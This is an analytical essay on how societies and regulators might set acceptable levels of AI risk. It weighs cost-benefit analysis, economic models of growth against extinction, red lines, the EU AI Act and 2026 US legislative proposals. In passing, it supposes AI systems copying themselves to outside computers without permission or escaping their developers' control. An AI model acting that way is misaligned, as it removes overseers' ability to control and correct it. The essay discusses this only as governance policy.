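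System A passes easily at 1 in 1,000. But an agent with a 1 in 400 chance would also pass, even though it would be twice as dangerous as the staff and would break any rule requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the old one. The company would keep the $60,000 while the residents bore the extra risk. Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so a company that relies on it should at least return some of the savings to the people at risk, for example through lower bills.

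The $30 million is easy to estimate because doctors know what contaminated water does. Harms with no precedent are harder to estimate. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would estimate the size of the loss but not its probability.

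### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million per death is a "value of a statistical life". Economists derive it from what people will pay to reduce small risks, so it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) takes about $10 million as the typical value of a life for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live. This makes a year of life worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

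The figure becomes less reliable as the risk gets larger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies it to a 1% chance of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Few people could pay that at once. He finds that if the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of national output a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

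Richer people can also pay more for safety. If a company used local figures, it would calculate a lower cost for the same accident in a poor town than in a rich one, so it could justify running a more dangerous system in the poor town. Using one figure everywhere avoids this.

### The maritime ratio of benefit to deaths

Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators calculated the benefit to society needed to outweigh the risk of one death, without valuing each benefit separately. The regulators took the ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue as the measure of benefit. They then applied the same ratio to ships.

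As an invented example, if airlines earn $800 billion and cause 400 deaths a year, the ratio is $2 billion per death. At that ratio, a ferry company that earns $500 million a year could cause at most 0.25 expected deaths a year, or one every four years. An AI company that earns $40 billion a year could cause at most 20.

Revenue is a poor measure of what AI contributes. Koessler and colleagues object that it may leave out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. A laboratory that gave away a model for designing antibiotics would earn nothing, so the ratio would allow it no deaths. A company that doubled its prices without losing customers would double its allowance, even though its product was no safer or more useful. The ratio suits shipping better because shipping companies mostly sell transport, and fares roughly reflect its value.

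### The gross disproportion test

Cost-benefit analysis can also show when the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, at which point ALARP no longer requires the measure.

Suppose a measure costs $20 million and prevents 0.5 expected deaths. If preventing one death is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $5 million, a quarter of the cost. Whether the company must adopt the measure depends on the highest ratio of cost to benefit that the regulator requires companies to accept.

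| Accepted factor | Most the company must spend for this benefit | Is the $20 million measure required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | $5 million | No |
| 3 | $15 million | No |
| 10 | $50 million | Yes |

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, point out that neither ALARP nor the EU's AI Act defines "grossly disproportionate". A factor above 1 makes sense because estimates tend to miss some of the harm, and because the company creates the risk while other people bear it. A regulator could also use a higher factor for systems close to the upper limit, where an error in the estimate matters more.

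The result can depend on how the company groups its measures. Suppose the $20 million pays for an alarm and a backup sensor. The alarm costs $2 million and prevents 0.4 expected deaths, a benefit worth twice its cost. The sensor costs $18 million and prevents 0.1, so it costs 18 times its benefit. Together they cost four times their benefit. If the company assessed them as one package with a factor of 3, it could reject both, even though the alarm's benefit exceeds its cost. With a factor of 10, it would have to buy both, even though the sensor would fail the test if assessed separately. The definition that Novelli and colleagues quote avoids this by comparing each additional sacrifice with the additional reduction in risk.

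For an AI developer, the main cost of a safety measure may be delay. A month of extra testing might cost $5 million in salaries and $45 million in lost sales. If it prevents 0.5 expected deaths, valued at $10 million each, its benefit is $5 million. The cost equals the benefit if only salaries count, and is ten times as large if lost sales count too. Lost sales probably should not count in full, because customers who buy from a rival instead still get most of the product's benefit. A regulator should decide how to count them before the developer submits its figures.

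### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The same reasoning is much harder to apply when AI might make everyone rich or kill everyone. In a 2023 working paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, Jones examines how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth.

In his simplest model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should stop when the value of a year of life equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10 years of consumption. A year of life is currently worth 6 years of consumption, and that value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

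The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, well-being on Jones's scale equals 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and average US consumption today is 1. An average American is then at 6 and could never get past 7, even with infinite wealth.

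| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on under any of the three values of γ. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Such a model can settle little, because few people could confidently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, yet with γ at 1 that difference reduces the recommended use from 40 years to none.

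His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, growth either rises to 10% or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case.

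| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Singularity | Singularity, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little when γ is 2 or 3 because well-being has a ceiling. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, raising well-being from 6 to its ceiling of 7 would be worth a risk of at most 1 in 7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which reduces the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

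The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer lives. A lower death rate directly offsets the chance of extinction, since both affect how long people survive. Someone who would not accept a 5% chance of death for a tenfold income might accept a much higher chance for another century of life.

These percentages are far above the limits in any safety-critical industry. Even the lowest, 1.9%, is almost two million times Russell's proposed yearly limit of 1 in 100 million, although Jones's figure covers a single decision. Much of the difference comes from the size of the assumed benefit. A developer that cited these figures would therefore need evidence that its own product would bring 10% growth or double life expectancy, and that society could not get the same benefit more safely.

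Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a stricter conclusion. They model several futures in which AI takes over the main economic and political decisions. Assuming a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, they find that a planner acting for humanity may prefer to give up such AI if the chance of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. This conclusion changes only if well-being has no ceiling, and even then the planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk.

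Jones's first model leaves out growth from sources other than AI. Houlden (2024) adds 2% annual growth in the years when the AI is off. In one case, this shortens the best period for running the AI from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes the AI not worth using. A benefit should count in favour of a risky system only to the extent that society would not have had it without the system.

### Future generations and the people at risk

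Extinction would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. A commenter in the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that the model leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". The criticism is partly unfair, because Jones does examine what happens when the future counts for more. In that case, without longer lives, the acceptable risk from a singularity falls towards zero.

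If AI lengthens lives, the result is the opposite. When Jones lowers the discount rate (the rate at which the model reduces the value of future well-being), the acceptable risk rises to about 91% for γ of 2 or 3. The lower death rate also makes the population grow faster forever, so the future with AI becomes about 11 times as valuable as the future without it. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both results assume that society could never extend lives without accepting the risk from AI. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same within 200 years, a planner who cares about the distant future has little reason to risk that future to get longer lives sooner.

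In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could extend this to 1,400. Launching it raises their life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of immediate death below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is about 33%.

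This arithmetic shows when average life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. At a risk of 96%, almost everyone alive would probably die at once, with only a small chance that people would instead be able to live for centuries. Bostrom's later calculations allow for delay, for giving less weight to distant years and for differences in quality of life. His main point is that no option is free of risk. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, so he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation.

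A patient can refuse an operation, however, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out consent as well as future generations. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, and Bostrom's calculation does not test it.

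People with different incomes may also have good reasons to disagree. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to an average American but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, so the American should refuse AI and the poorer person should accept it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

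### A proportionality test for rights

Novelli and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit for the AI Act because it uses one measure, usually market prices, while the Act protects fundamental rights. They propose a test, based on legal philosopher Robert Alexy's work, that compares how much a restriction damages one value with how much it protects another.

The test has three parts. A restriction must promote a legitimate aim. If two restrictions would serve that aim equally well, the authority must choose the less intrusive one. The more a restriction harms one value, the more important it must be to protect the competing value.

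A formula makes the third part more precise:

weight = (interference × general importance of the restricted value) / (need for protection × general importance of the protected value)

If an AI system helps the police by sorting people by their physical features, restricting it interferes with public safety but protects privacy. Novelli and colleagues, working from a draft of the Act, score the interference for each of its four risk categories: 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited risk, 4 for high risk and 16 for unacceptable risk, which means a ban. They score the need for protection on the same scale. They suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is proportionate, while a lower result means that the rules are too soft and a higher one that they are too strict.

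If public safety and privacy have the same general importance, those two values cancel out and the results are as follows.

| Need to protect privacy | Minimal-risk rules | Limited-risk rules | High-risk rules | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1, proportionate | 2, proportionate | 4, proportionate | 16, too strict |
| Moderate (2) | 0.5, too soft | 1, proportionate | 2, proportionate | 8, too strict |
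| Severe (4) | 0.25, too soft | 0.5, too soft | 1, proportionate | 4, proportionate |
| Major (16) | 0.06, too soft | 0.13, too soft | 0.25, too soft | 1, proportionate |

The formula gives a single category only in the last row. If the need to protect privacy is severe, it would be proportionate either to let the police use the system under high-risk rules or to ban it. The second part of the test can settle the choice if the high-risk rules protect privacy as well as a ban would. Otherwise, the authority still has to choose between them.

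The upper end of the range works like a disproportion factor of 4, and nothing in the method shows that 4 is better than 3 or 10. The scores are also flexible in practice, since the paper's worked examples give the need for protection an 8, which is not on the paper's scale. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can fix compulsory numbers for fundamental rights in advance, and say assessors can make the comparisons without numbers.

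The test is still useful for opening decisions to challenge, because an authority has to state which value it is restricting and how severely, and explain why a milder rule would not be enough. It suits a dispute between policing and privacy better than a question about catastrophe. Its scale stops at 16, so an AI system that threatened thousands of lives would score "major", the same as one that threatened everyone.

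### Red lines

All these methods let a large enough benefit justify a larger risk. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less, a singularity justifies any chance of extinction short of certainty, a result Jones finds unappealing. Weighing risks this way also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits, since nobody can check a promise of unlimited wealth before the product exists.

A red line removes that incentive. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, or $1 billion if each death is valued at $10 million. If the system brings $5 billion a year in benefits, it passes a cost-benefit test. A red line that limits the yearly chance of such an accident to 1 in a million would rule it out, even if the benefits were $500 billion.

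Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat some risks as intolerable, so they prohibit the weapons instead of managing their use. Raman and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in the University of California, Berkeley's recommendations on intolerable risk, as does the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for international limits. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies committed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That condition makes the commitment weaker than a weapons treaty, because a company can cross the threshold if it judges its safeguards adequate.

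The usual objection to banning any chance of catastrophe is that the ban would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that a translation program will never contribute to a war. Refusing to build AI could also lead to catastrophe, for example if the world then fails to stop a pandemic that AI could have helped contain, so the ban would prohibit both building AI and not building it.

This objection defeats a red line at zero risk, but a red line can take other forms.

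| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | No AI system may copy itself to an outside computer without permission | It misses harm that comes about in other ways |
| Capability | No company may release a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent | It also blocks legitimate uses, and tests may miss the ability |
| Probability | No AI system may have more than a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of causing extinction | It relies on an estimate that nobody can check |

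The draft AI Act that Novelli and colleagues examined bans some conduct outright, such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and treat them unfairly as a result. An inspector can establish that a system does this without estimating the chance of a disaster. For dangers as poorly understood as loss of control, this is a strong reason to prefer limits on conduct and capability to a limit on probability.

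Benefits still influence where a red line goes. Koessler and colleagues write that regulators should always consider benefits when they define a threshold, but that when they use it, existing guidance often excludes benefits for risks above the unacceptable level. A government might set its limit on the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 million, instead of a stricter 1 in 100 billion, because it expects AI to cure diseases. Once it has set the limit, a developer cannot justify an exception by promising more cures.

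The draft Act also makes exceptions to its red lines. It prohibits the police from using AI to identify people remotely in public places, but permits this for a limited time in specific circumstances, such as a terrorist attack. Exceptions like this bring benefits back into the decision. They weaken a red line less if the law lists them in advance, because officials then cannot invent exceptions under pressure.

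A red line rules out any system that crosses it, even one that crosses it only slightly and would have saved thousands of lives. This makes red lines a bad way to regulate ordinary risks, such as a delivery robot that might injure a pedestrian, where regulators have accident data and can correct mistakes. They work better for disasters that would be irreversible and whose probability is disputed. A regulator can use both methods by checking the red lines first and applying cost-benefit analysis only to the systems that stay within them.

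### Wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing a system

Any limit will sometimes block a safe system or allow a dangerous one, because risk estimates are uncertain. A stricter limit blocks more safe systems and allows fewer dangerous ones.

If the regulator can put a cost on each error, it can calculate how to balance them. It should block a system when the chance that the system is dangerous exceeds

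cost of wrongly blocking / (cost of wrongly blocking + cost of wrongly allowing)

Suppose blocking a safe system loses $100 million in benefits and allowing a dangerous one causes $10 billion in harm. The expected losses are equal when the chance that a system is dangerous is 1 in 101, so the regulator should block any system with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If 100 systems each had a 2% chance, the regulator would block them all, including about 98 safe ones. This would lose about $9.8 billion in benefits, while allowing all 100 would cause about $20 billion in harm.

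The same costs can help a regulator choose between tests. In this example, 10 of 1,000 systems are dangerous.

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems allowed | 1 | 4 |
| Safe systems blocked | 100 | 10 |
| Total cost if each dangerous system causes $10 billion in harm | $20 billion | $41 billion |
| Total cost if each causes $1 billion in harm | $11 billion | $5 billion |

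The strict test is better for the larger harm and the lenient test for the smaller one, so a developer should not use the same standard of proof for a biased advertising tool as for a model that could help make a biological weapon.

It also matters whether anyone can correct the error. A company can test a blocked system again next year, but it cannot take back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

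Bostrom emphasises that delay can also cause irreversible harm. If superintelligence would cure ageing, many people would die during a six-month pause who could otherwise have lived. Even so, in his model, waiting is often better when the initial risk is high and safety research is making progress, though typically for less than ten years. Houlden estimates the effect of a six-month pause that reduces the AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, the pause lowers the value of the future by up to about 0.4% or raises it by up to 3.27%. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk (to 0.9%) or the future is given more weight.

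On these estimates, the case for blocking a system depends on what happens during the delay. If nobody uses the time to make the system safer, people lose its benefits for six months and then face the same risk. A regulator that orders a pause should therefore specify which tests or safeguards the developer must complete before it can apply again.

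## Who sets the level

The water company's engineers can estimate that System A has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of making about 200 people ill, but their training gives them no authority to accept that risk for the 20,000 residents who drink the water. People easily assume that an expert's estimate of a risk also settles who may accept it on other people's behalf, which is a separate question.

The choice of which estimate to report can also determine whether a risk is accepted. Suppose the limit is 1 in 500 and the engineers' best guess is 1 in 1,000, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 1 in 300. The agent passes if they report the best guess and fails if they report the top of the range. Choosing between the two figures means deciding how much danger the residents should bear, so whoever sets the limit should also specify how cautious the estimate must be.

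The most direct way to get authority is to ask everyone at risk, as surgeons do with their patients. The water company can't do this, because every house gets the same water and a single refusal would stop the project for the other 19,999 people. It has to rely on indirect consent, in which residents elect the people who decide, find out what they decided, and can vote them out. Häggström demands the consent of most of the world's population, but no institution could hold that vote. Indirect consent is weaker than a patient's own consent, and weaker still if the decision-maker profits from the risk, as the water company does by saving $60,000 a year.

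### Developers, regulators, standards bodies, courts and the public

| | Knowledge | Incentives | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know their own models best | Earn money from release and lose it through delay | Answer to their owners |
| Regulators | Can combine company data with secret intelligence, if the law gives them access | Get more blame for accidents than for lost benefits, but companies may influence them | Answer to an elected government |
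| Standards bodies | Draw on engineers from many companies | Members often work for companies that will have to follow the standard | Have little public accountability |
| Courts | Depend on the evidence that each side presents | Have no stake in the result | Have legal authority, but usually over one case at a time |
| The public | Know what they value, but rarely the technical details | Bear the harm and share the benefits | Have the strongest claim to decide |

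The best argument for letting developers set the level is that they can act quickly. A company that sees an alarming test result can stop training the model the same day, and it can adopt a limit years before a legislature passes one. But a company that sets a strict limit alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

Some large developers now want governments to take over part of the decision. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) warns that some AI capabilities could become too consequential for private companies to control alone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the US government's main institution for the safety of the most advanced AI. Their motives may be mixed, since large firms can usually afford regulation more easily than small ones. Still, their support for a government role makes it harder to argue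 that only developers can make these decisions.

Regulators have a stronger claim to set the level because they answer to governments that voters can remove. In the United Kingdom, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The first of the ten gaps it identifies in British AI policy is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds.

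Its report also shows that a government can have the authority to set a limit without the means to enforce it. AISI tests advanced models only with the developers' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action if AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. A limit set by the British government could therefore have little effect on the models that endanger people in Britain, even with full democratic backing there.

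Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the US government to set binding standards and use its own examiners to check compliance. Under its plan, accredited private verifiers would help only once their market is robust enough to resist capture.

Standards bodies are best placed to settle how to measure a risk. Their engineers know how systems fail, and a common method makes results from thousands of companies comparable. Courts are good at hearing both sides and publishing reasons, and over many cases judges can work out from actual accidents what reasonable care means. This approach suits an AI medical adviser that harms patients one at a time, but not a risk of catastrophe, where waiting for the first accident would be too late.

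The best argument for letting the public set the level is that residents know better than any engineer how a week of illness would affect them and how much they want a lower water bill. Judging this takes little technical knowledge, though residents do need someone to explain what a 1 in 1,000 risk means.

Each group is good at a different part of the work, so they can share the decision. For the water company, it would probably be best if the engineers estimated the risk with a method from a standards body and an independent expert checked the estimate. The elected local council would set the limit after hearing from residents. A court could hear complaints that the council had ignored the evidence or broken the law.

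### "Judged to be acceptable" in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that evaluate job or university applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage the system's risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical level and does not specify who decides what is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, because it carries out the risk management and in most cases certifies its own compliance, though national authorities can investigate later.

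Lawmakers disagreed about how demanding this duty should be. The European Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, while the European Parliament wanted to add a test of what is reasonably acceptable. These positions are described in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser, 2023), which summarises a paper Fraser wrote with José-Miguel Bello y Villarino during the negotiations.

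Suppose an admissions system wrongly rejects 400 qualified applicants a year. Each round of extra checks costs €500,000 and halves the number of wrongful rejections, and the provider can run as many rounds as it likes.

| Round of checks | Wrongful rejections left | Cost per rejection prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | €2,500 |
| 2 | 100 | €5,000 |
| 3 | 50 | €10,000 |
| 4 | 25 | €20,000 |

Taken literally, "as far as possible" requires the provider to keep adding measures, because one more is always available. A reasonableness test lets the provider stop when another measure costs too much for what it achieves. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would also let the provider consider whether a measure makes the system less useful, and whether the risk is serious enough to deserve limited resources. They draw on negligence law, where courts regularly decide how much care is enough.

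Fraser and Bello y Villarino draw their evidence for the dangers of a strict rule from medical devices. The European Commission required a change to the international risk management standard so that manufacturers selling in Europe had to reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino surveyed the industry's responses and found that the rule left companies unsure when to stop reducing risks. It also seemed to encourage companies to hide their cost-benefit analyses instead of abandoning them. Hiding them is worse than disclosing them because nobody outside the company can then challenge the trade-offs.

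The final Act did not fully adopt either proposal. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and it omits "reasonably" before "judged to be acceptable". An expensive measure can still be technically feasible, so the provider in the example could have to pay for the fourth round. However, another paragraph limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This gives the provider some basis for arguing that a further round would be unreasonable.

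Fraser also questions who would decide what risk is acceptable under the strict rule. The draft allowed for the "state of the art", as reflected in technical standards, so a provider that met the standard could say it had reduced the risk as far as possible. The people who write the standards, and the large companies whose practices shape them, would then effectively decide which risks to fundamental rights are acceptable. Fraser doubts that they have the human rights expertise or the political legitimacy to do so.

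Reasonableness is the better rule for deciding how much safety work to require, but it doesn't fully answer that objection, because the provider still does the first weighing and is likely to value preventing a wrongful rejection less than the rejected applicant would. Fraser accepts that these judgments need input from affected groups and guidance from regulators with the right expertise. For the admissions system, a regulator could publish the maximum a provider must spend to prevent one wrongful rejection. If that maximum were €12,000, the provider would have to complete three rounds.

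The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied Article 9 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Because the supporting standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone this to no later than December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing the risk management standard. Even when finished, it may not set a level of acceptable risk. The medical device standard has manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and an AI standard on the same pattern would leave the level to the provider.

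### The Australian survey on aviation safety

Another way to find the level is to ask the people at risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The article doesn't quote the survey question, so readers can't tell whether respondents were predicting that AI will be that safe or demanding that it should be.

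Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He writes that expert assessments of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher, and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. He doesn't show the calculation, but he appears to be comparing expected deaths per year. 150 deaths times 4,000 is 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, which matches his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day with about 330 people on each.

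At 600,000 a year, deaths would add up to 45 million over the 75 years to 2100, or about 0.56% of 8 billion people. Noetel reports that forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. A 2% chance gives 45 million expected deaths if the average catastrophe kills a little over a quarter of humanity. If it killed 1% instead, the gap would shrink from 4,000-fold to about 140-fold.

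So the size of the gap comes mostly from the forecasts and an assumption about how many people a catastrophe would kill. The respondents supplied only the comparison with aviation. Aviation's figure is also a record of real deaths, while the AI figure is an average over possible futures. Noetel calls the AI figure the level of risk Australians currently face, but the forecasts run to 2100 and presumably include AI systems that don't exist yet.

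The 94% is good evidence that people want AI to be very safe. If the 933 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points. But the result gives little support for any particular number, because few respondents are likely to know how safe flying is, and AI has no equivalent of a flight. If a regulator allowed AI the same 150 expected deaths a year worldwide, the limit on human extinction would be about 1 in 53 million per year. That is close to Russell's 1 in 100 million, but the respondents did not choose either number.

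Other answers in the same survey suggest much looser limits. Half the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, but the other half did not rule it out. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample both expected aviation-level safety and did not rule out the 1% risk. By the calculation above, a 1% risk by 2100 would be about 2,000 times worse than aviation.

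The survey also found that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. A 0.5% risk would still be about 1,000 times worse than aviation, and supporting the delay doesn't mean accepting that risk.

The survey may be more useful for deciding who should set the level than what the level should be. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. When asked to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Most respondents evidently want someone other than the companies to set limits, but doubt their government will do it properly.

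### Framing and deliberative panels

People who want aviation-level safety but would consider a 1% risk may have answered both questions carefully. Few people already have a figure for acceptable risk, so they work one out from whatever the question mentions. The first question compares AI with a familiar, very safe technology, and the second includes a large benefit.

Even a change of wording can have a large effect on people's choices. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one response would certainly save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When told instead that 400 people would certainly die under the same response, only 22% preferred it.

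Survey answers also depend on the period over which the risk is stated. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year is about a 5% chance over 50 years, which sounds worse. If the water company wanted a lenient answer from its residents, it could quote the yearly chance and mention the lower bills. An opponent of the agent could quote the 50-year chance and mention the 200 sick people, and both surveys would be accurate. Revealed preference avoids hypothetical questions, but it has the problems that Fischhoff and colleagues found.

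A deliberative panel tries to reduce these effects by giving people time and several versions of the same facts. The council could run one for the water company as follows:

1. It picks 30 residents by lottery, adjusts the selection to match the town's mix of ages and incomes, and pays them for their time.
2. The residents record how much risk they would accept before they learn more.
3. Engineers, a doctor and a critic of the project give evidence. They present the risk as a yearly chance, a 50-year chance and a number of sick people.
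4. The residents question the witnesses and discuss the choice in small groups, each with a neutral chair.
5. They answer the original question again and write down their reasons.

The panel's reasons are often more useful than its final vote. If most of the panel would accept the agent only with a second laboratory check, the council learns about an option that was not in the survey. Comparing the panel's first and final answers also shows how much the first ones depended on the wording.

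Panels also have weaknesses. Whoever writes the briefing can steer the result, so supporters and critics of the project should both approve the briefing. A 60% majority of a 30-member panel is only 18 people, and a second panel might well decide differently. The panel's consent also doesn't mean that the other 19,970 residents have consented. The council should therefore make the final decision, publish the panel's report, and explain any departure from it. If an AI system could harm people worldwide, a panel from one country can't speak for people in other countries.

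### US proposals from autumn 2026

In the United States, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked Senate leaders on 16 September to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Senators were already discussing a legal duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Like the reasonableness test in Europe, a duty of care requires someone to decide what counts as reasonable.

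Three other proposals give more detail on who that would be: *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned plan for a government hazard scale; the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress; and Microsoft's December paper.

| Proposal | Who would set the level | Level stated |
|---|---|---|
| Government hazard scale | Federal science, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies | None |
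| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress sets the size of harm, and a federal court decides whether a model meets the test | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured; no probability |
| Microsoft's paper | Governments, using expertise from industry | None |

NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and other agencies would define a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models.

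The plan is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The nuclear categories work partly because inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a site holds. AI has no comparable quantity, so the agencies would probably have to rely on capability tests, and six months is a short time to agree on them.

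A scale of this kind also sets capability thresholds, not a risk threshold. The agencies could require certain safeguards for every model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, yet never disclose how much risk they think the safeguards leave. Congress could require them to publish the residual risk that each level allows, even though some of the evidence would have to stay secret.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. The draft reuses the severity figures in California's law but adds conditions. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department could block a model only by getting a federal court order, and no other agency or official could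 suspend one.

The imminence condition could exclude some of the largest risks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill a million people in the next 20 years. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but a judge might find that the harm isn't imminent. If a gang were using a model to plan a cyberattack on a hospital next week, with 60 lives at stake, that model would be much more likely to meet the condition.

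In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) also objects to the court's role. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

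This makes the test lopsided. The court considers the danger when it asks whether more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. But when it weighs the drawbacks of blocking, the draft does not require it to treat a threat to 5 million people differently from a threat to 51. A sensible judge would probably do so anyway, though the developer's lawyers could argue that the law does not require it.

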